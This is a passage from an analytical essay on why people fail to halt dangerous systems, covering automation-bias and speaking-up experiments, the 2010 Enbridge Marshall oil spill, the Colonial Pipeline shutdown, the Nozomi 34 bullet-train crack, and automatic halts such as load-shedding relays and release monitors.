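In many of the accidents described earlier, nobody saw a reason to stop. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested how an automatic warning system affects people's ability to notice trouble. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but their other instruments were always right.

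The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, even though they thought the aid less reliable than it was. Overall, they still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it.

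The students had the authority to press the right button but did not realize that they should. Fear of stopping production cannot explain these misses, because the students had no production to stop. FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position in 2003, when they kept relying on alarms that had stopped working. Trained operators know their equipment far better than the students knew the simulator, but they may also have seen the alarms work for years.

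In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether people monitor automation more carefully when they have to answer for their mistakes. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew a simulator in which they could overlook something the automation had missed, or follow it when it was wrong. The researchers varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect on these errors.

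When Mosier and colleagues reanalysed their results, they did find a difference between pilots who felt accountable and those who did not, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also drew conclusions about people who perceived themselves as accountable. Such comparisons cannot show that accountability makes people careful, because careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

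The evidence on whether accountability improves performance is mixed. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins cites an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that it can. But Wilkins notes that much of the research on accountability has concerned dealings between people, and little has examined how people deal with automation.

The pilot study is more relevant to trained operators, but it may underestimate what an employer could achieve. Pilots already answer to their airline and their licensing authority, so an experimenter can add little to the pressure they feel, whereas an employer can offer a promotion or threaten dismissal. But employers also hold operators accountable for output, so stricter accountability could make an operator check the instruments more often and still be less willing to stop the system when a reading looks odd.

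### Challenging a superior

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested whether trainee anaesthetists would challenge a senior colleague they knew was doing something wrong. In a simulated operation, the patient had refused blood transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons, but the supervisor ordered one during a crisis. The team was formal and observed rank in some sessions, and was friendly and informal in others. Most of the trainees gave the blood, and most did not question the order even in the informal team.

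The patient's refusal was explicit, so deference is a better explanation than misunderstanding. Operators also deferred during the startup at Watts Bar, but they argued against the instruction before carrying it out, and most of the trainees did not. The trainees may also have thought that saving the patient's life mattered more than respecting the refusal, or that the supervisor would be held responsible for the decision. Some may have taken the choice less seriously than they would have in a hospital, because a simulated patient cannot be wronged.

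Burtscher (2020) analysed recordings of 39 teams of nurses and doctors in simulated emergencies and found that hierarchy and leadership had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke up. However, a nurse who speaks up often may still keep quiet about the one decision that needs to be stopped.

Training people to speak up has had mixed results. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) describes a trial with 71 fully trained, practising anaesthetists in Boston. Before a simulated operation, 35 of them took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. The other 36 took it afterwards. According to Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the trial's public record, the workshop included role-play and set phrases for raising a concern. The second group had a lesson in resuscitation before the simulation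 instead.

During the operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone at a bad moment, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's veins. The trained and untrained doctors did not differ significantly in any of the three events. But the trial was small. If half of the untrained doctors spoke up, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if about 80% of the trained doctors did so. It could have missed a smaller effect of the workshop.

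The reasons the anaesthetists most often gave afterwards for hesitating included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. They found it easier to speak up when they were certain of the consequences or could get a second opinion. Some said that knowing the other person had made it easier, and others said it had made it harder.

Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) had a better result with trainees in *Challenging authority during an emergency*. Those who learned specific ways of challenging a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general training in teamwork. Trainees may have had more to learn than the practising doctors in Boston, or fewer settled habits to change. Friedman and colleagues also tested the same skill they had taught, challenging a supervisor, whereas the Boston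 doctors had to deal with a surgeon, a nurse and a colleague.

Both courses taught doctors how to raise an objection, which a senior colleague could still reject. An experiment could instead test stop-work authority by telling half the trainees beforehand that any team member may stop a transfusion, then giving everyone the same order. If the trainees with that right still gave the blood, a written policy would probably do little for a superintendent such as Davidson on Claymore, who kept asking his manager to stop production when he may have had the power to stop it himself.

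## Fixed limits and automatic halts

A company can decide in advance when a system must stop, so that the person on duty doesn't have to weigh the danger or argue with a superior. It can set a rule for staff to apply, such as stopping the system if a reading is still unexplained after ten minutes, or install a device that halts the system automatically. The Canadian pipeline company Enbridge had such a ten-minute limit, and its control room staff broke it twice on one morning in July 2010.

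### Enbridge's ten-minute rule

The limit came from an earlier accident, in March 1991, when an Enbridge pipeline burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Control room staff in Edmonton blamed the alarms on faulty instruments and on column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms in a pipe when the pressure drops too low. They pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. Enbridge then required controllers to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives this history in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), its report on the later accident.

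On 25 July 2010, Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, burst near Marshall in the last minute of a planned shutdown. On a controller's screen, a burst pipe looks much like column separation.

| Time (Eastern) | What the control room learned | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 17:58 | The pressure at Marshall collapses, and a leak alarm follows within five minutes | Blame column separation and leave the line shut for ten hours, as planned |
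| 26 July, 04:04 | Leak alarms return, and the pressure at Marshall stays near zero | Pump for 59 minutes |
| 07:20 | The same | Pump for 32 minutes |
| 10:16 | A controller has found the pressure collapse in the previous day's data | Ask a regional manager, who sees no need to send anyone to look and agrees to a third start |
| 11:17 | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek | Start closing valves within a minute |

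About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of it. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost $767 million by October 2011.

### How the limit stretched

The 1991 rule applied to changes "for which a reason cannot be established", so controllers could satisfy it with a wrong explanation. When a leak alarm sounded, controllers asked an analyst to interpret it, and had to shut the line down only if the analysis took more than ten minutes. On the evening of the rupture, the analyst attributed the alarm to column separation within seven minutes.

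Enbridge had a stricter procedure for column separation, which required a shutdown if controllers could not refill the gap within ten minutes. At about 04:24, the controller reported that the line had been running for ten minutes with almost no pressure beyond Marshall. A shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. Another controller then pointed out a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent out for comment in May. Under the draft, the ten minutes began only after the pipe should have filled, which a second shift lead estimated would take about 20 minutes. This extended the limit to about 30 minutes, which the crew also exceeded.

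The draft was meant for a line that staff knew was partly empty, and they were supposed to estimate the filling time before starting the pumps. At Marshall, they estimated it with the pumps already running. One controller told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding ten minutes.

According to the NTSB, controllers had the final authority to stop the flow without fear of repercussions. The controller had doubts during the first restart, when he told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line had drained "or else I'm leaking", but he ended that restart only when a shift lead told him to. After the second restart he said, "Something about this feels wrong."

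The control room had come to treat the analyst as its leader. The analyst's instructions left the decision to start the line with the controller, and he told investigators that it was the controller's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. The controller and his supervisors still relied on the analyst's opinion that the alarm was false. Misplaced trust in an expert explains the restarts better than fear of blame.

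Past false alarms made that opinion easy to believe. The analyst said that three of every five calls he received in a typical shift concerned column separation. But the control room's alarm records, which staff could have checked but did not, showed only three column-separation alarms on Line 6B in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat.

The cost of a halt is also a poor explanation. The accident kept the line out of service until September and cost Enbridge $13.2 million in revenue, so a day's delay cost less than $400,000. If staying shut would have halved the cleanup cost, it was worthwhile at any chance of a leak above about 1 in 1,000. The controller thought a leak was one of two possibilities. The proposed federal penalty of $3.7 million was small by comparison, although Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* describes it as a record.

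The pumps ran for 91 minutes in all, at an average of about 7,500 gallons a minute. If the crew had obeyed the ten-minute limit, a single run would have added about 75,000 gallons instead of 683,000, making the whole spill about 72% smaller. This assumes that they did not restart the line afterward. The procedure required the shift lead to have field staff check for a leak before a restart, but nobody went to look.

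The limit may even have made managers less careful. They were confident that no leak could become serious, because the pumps would stop within ten minutes. The regional manager, like the manager on Claymore, also mistook a lack of calls for a good sign. He reasoned that nobody had phoned to report oil, but residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 21:25 the previous evening, and those calls did not reach Enbridge.

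### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline's control room shut down a much larger system on less direct evidence of danger. Just before 05:00 on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told Congress that the employee soon informed the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 05:55 and had confirmed by 06:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

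The supervisor wanted to keep the malicious software out of the computers that run the pipeline, if it had not already reached them. He did not have to show that it had. The halt was also far more disruptive than leaving Line 6B shut would have been. Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response* reports that the attack affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply.

The main difference from Marshall is probably that a ransom note is much harder to explain away than a low pressure reading. Colonial's staff also seem to have known how to respond. In *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*, Blount says that employees did "what they were trained to do" and calls the halt "absolutely the right decision". But he was defending his company before Congress and had good reason to describe its response as orderly.

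The halt was also less immediate than it first appears, because almost an hour passed between the discovery of the note and the start of the shutdown. Blount's timeline does not show how much of that time the supervisor spent deciding. Carrying out the halt took only about 15 minutes.

### Nozomi 34

On 11 December 2017, the bullet train Nozomi 34 left Hakata, in south-western Japan, for Tokyo at 13:33. Onboard staff soon noticed a burning smell and a strange noise, but the train ran for more than three hours before anyone looked underneath it. Engineers later found a crack in the frame that holds the wheels of one carriage. The crack reached 146 mm up the side of a beam 170 mm high. Transport officials said the train could have derailed if it had kept running, according to The Jakarta Post's *First serious incident for Japan bullet train as crack found* (2017). None of the roughly 1,000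 passengers was hurt.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2019) reconstructs the conversations that kept the train moving. Three maintenance workers boarded at Okayama at about 15:15. One told the dispatcher, who controlled the train from an office, that he would like to inspect the underside, but asked whether there was time. The dispatcher asked whether anything prevented the train from running. The worker said he did not think the problem was that serious, but could not tell without looking underneath.

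The maintenance worker then suggested an inspection at Shin-Osaka, the last station before another company, JR Central, took over the train. The dispatcher did not hear him because he had taken the receiver from his ear to answer a colleague. When the dispatcher came back on the line, he asked the worker to wait. A second maintenance worker, listening in, took this to mean that the dispatcher was arranging the inspection.

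The dispatcher assumed that the maintenance workers, as the experts, would say plainly if the train had to stop, but they thought the decision was his. His questions also encouraged them to play down their doubts, since he asked whether it was "all right" to consider that there was no problem.

At Nagoya, JR Central's maintenance workers heard a rattle as the train came in. Their depot asked the dispatcher to hold the train, and he did so after the doors had closed for departure. The workers found oil leaking under the carriage and took the train out of service. The first group had said they would like an inspection, while JR Central's depot asked outright for a halt.

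JR West, which ran the train as far as Shin-Osaka, already required crews to stop immediately if they heard an abnormal noise that seemed dangerous or unusual, even if they did not know the cause. According to JR West, the rule did not apply because the crew did not think the situation was dangerous. But one maintenance worker had told the dispatcher he was sure the train was not in its usual state.

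The two companies also differed in how they treated reports of strange noises between April and the day of the incident.

| Company | Reports of abnormal noise | Maintenance staff boarded to inspect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR West | 101 | 4 | 4% |
| JR Central | 156 | 127 | 81% |

The Board warns that the reports may not be directly comparable, and JR West usually inspected its trains at the end of the journey. Even so, JR Central's staff were used to checking a train because of a noise, while a request for such a check was unusual at JR West.

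In July 2018 Japan's transport ministry told railways to adopt the policy "do not hesitate to stop the train when the safety could not be ensured". The Board also wanted the railways' manuals to require a stop when staff could not tell what was wrong. JR West had received 101 noise reports in 255 days, so halting a train for each one would have meant a stop every two or three days. A rule to stop when in doubt lets the crew decide faster and finish diagnosing the fault after the train has stopped. However, somebody still has to admit doubt, and JR West's earlier rule had failed at that step.

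JR West's other changes may therefore matter more. Dispatchers were to ask "Will you inspect the vehicle?" instead of whether anything prevented the train from running. A maintenance worker can answer yes to the new question on suspicion alone. The company also posted people with maintenance experience to the dispatch office and planned joint exercises for dispatchers and maintenance workers.

### Automatic load shedding

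Some failures are too fast for any rule that people have to apply. On a power grid, generators spin in step at a speed that sets the frequency, which is 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. If power plants fail, the remaining generators slow down as they give up some of their energy of motion to meet demand. The frequency initially falls at a rate of about

f × d / 2H

Here f is the normal frequency, d is the missing generation as a share of demand, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could meet demand on its own. If the missing generation is 10% of demand and H is four seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 Hz a second.

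Under-frequency relays measure the grid's frequency and open breakers when it falls to a set limit. Engineers usually arrange the relays in groups that act one after another, so that no more customers lose power than necessary.

| Seconds after the loss | Frequency | What happens | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 Hz | Power plants fail | 10% |
| 0.9 | 59.3 Hz | The first group of relays cuts 5% of demand | 5% |
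| 1.7 | 59.0 Hz | The second group cuts another 5% | None |

Frequency on a real grid would fall slightly further, because relays and breakers take a fraction of a second to act. An operator could not read the alarm in that time. The relays therefore shorten all four intervals, from noticing the problem to carrying out the response, but only because engineers have already decided which customers to disconnect and when.

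Under-voltage relays protect a smaller area than under-frequency relays. They normally wait a few seconds before acting, because a short circuit elsewhere can lower the voltage briefly and then clear. Too short a wait causes false stops, but the voltage may collapse before the relays act if the wait is too long. In Ohio in 2003, the voltage at one substation fell to about 91% of normal. Relays set to act at 92% might have cut off customers before the control room understood the danger. Under-frequency relays would not have acted at that stage, because an overloaded line does not lower the frequency while total generation still matches demand.

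Relays can also do the wrong thing when the grid changes. If a district's solar panels produce more power than the district uses, opening its breaker during a shortage takes power away from the grid and makes the shortage worse.

### Stopping a faulty software release

A program can also handle rollbacks that engineers would otherwise order by hand. It sends a new version to a few servers, compares their errors with those on servers running the old version, and stops the release if the difference exceeds a limit.

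Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases a year, of which 20 are faulty. Its monitor halts 90% of the faulty releases and 5% of the good ones. That makes 18 necessary halts and 49 false ones, so almost three-quarters of the halts are false. The monitor is still well worth having if a faulty release costs the company 100 times as much as a false halt.

Engineers may not see it that way, because most of the halts they see are false alarms. Suppose they start overriding half of the halts without investigating. The company could instead set a stricter condition for halting, which would stop only 80% of the faulty releases but just 1% of the good ones.

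| Monitor | Faulty releases that get through | False stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, with no overrides | 2 | 49 | 249 |
| Sensitive, with half the halts overridden | 11 | About 25 | About 1,125 |
| Stricter, with no overrides | 4 | About 10 | About 410 |

The sensitive monitor is in theory the best of the three, but it becomes the worst once engineers stop trusting it. A designer who ignores how people react to false stops may therefore set the limit too low.

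Any such monitor will miss some faults. A program that slowly fills a server's memory may look healthy during the hour of monitoring and crash two days later. Other changes bypass the gradual release, such as the command that Cloudflare's engineers sent to every server within seconds in December 2025.

### When a machine should stop a take-off

Aircraft takeoff shows why the better choice between a person and a machine can change within seconds. Before each flight, the crew works out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Above it, the pilots should take off on the remaining power, because they could no longer stop before the end of the runway.

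If an engine warning sounds during takeoff, before the plane reaches its decision speed, an automatic system could brake at once, even if the warning is false. A pilot could check the warning first, but might then brake too late.

Leaving the decision to the pilot means waiting for better information, so the earlier formula for an operator waiting for a second sensor applies here. If half of all warnings are false and an accident is 100 times as bad as an abandoned take-off, the machine should decide if the pilot has more than about a 1% chance of acting too late.

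That chance depends on the aircraft's speed. If the aircraft gains four knots a second and the pilot needs three seconds to react, a warning less than 12 knots below the decision speed comes too late for the pilot to act on. If the decision speed is 140 knots, the pilot could decide whether to stop until the aircraft reaches about 128 knots, and the machine could decide for the last three seconds. Above 140 knots the machine must not brake.

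The formula leaves out some difficulties. The crew calculates the decision speed from the aircraft's weight and the state of the runway, so a machine given the wrong weight would brake when it should not. A change of authority in the middle of a take-off could also surprise the pilot into working against the machine. If the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft, those three seconds create the double bind that Woods and colleagues warned about.

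### Which part of the delay each remedy shortens

| Remedy | Interval it shortens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for explaining a reading | Understanding and deciding | Staff accept a wrong explanation or restart the clock |
| Trained response to a recognisable event, as at Colonial | Deciding | The danger takes a form nobody trained for |
| Rule to stop when in doubt | Deciding, and the part of understanding that can wait until after the halt | Staff do not think that they are in doubt |
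| Sensor that raises an alarm | Noticing | The reading stays inside the limit, or staff dismiss the alarm |
| Relay, release monitor or take-off device | All four | The fault does not affect what the device measures |

A sensor's limit can be as hard to set as a person's stopping threshold. On Nozomi 34's previous trip that day, trackside detectors recorded a higher temperature than usual at the cracked frame, but the reading was within the permitted range. The Japan Transport Safety Board also found signs of the crack in the previous day's data from the carriage's air springs, but nobody was using that data to look for damage. The driver's monitor showed nothing abnormal, and a JR Central dispatcher relied on this when he let the train continue to Nagoya.

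### Would an automatic halt have worked at Marshall?

Enbridge could have set its leak alarm to shut down the pumps automatically, without an analyst's review. In 2010, analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about these alarms per 12-hour shift across the company's network. Shutting down at every alarm might therefore have stopped a pipeline several times a day, and managers would soon have wanted to disable the automatic shutdown.

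The same device would have been much less disruptive on Line 6B alone. Three alarms in the year before the rupture were attributed to column separation, so the device would have stopped the line falsely three times, not counting alarms with other causes. If each stop had lasted a full day, Enbridge would have lost just over $1 million in revenue. At that rate, the device would have broken even if it saved half the cleanup cost of one such spill every 350 years.

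An automatic halt would not have depended on the crew understanding the alarm. The first leak alarm came eight minutes into the first restart and 16 minutes into the second. If the pumps had stopped at each of those alarms, they would have run for 24 minutes instead of 91 and added about 180,000 gallons instead of 683,000, even if the crew had still blamed column separation for the alarms and restarted the line.

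That estimate assumes that the crew left the device switched on and did not keep restarting the line. Maintenance work had closed valves at another pumping station, and the leak-detection software had the wrong settings for those closures, so the analyst had to correct its pressure readings by hand during the first restart. Somebody had disabled a pressure sensor in the software three days before the rupture, and it stayed disabled until four hours afterwards. A crew that thought the alarms were false would have had a plausible reason to override an automatic halt too.
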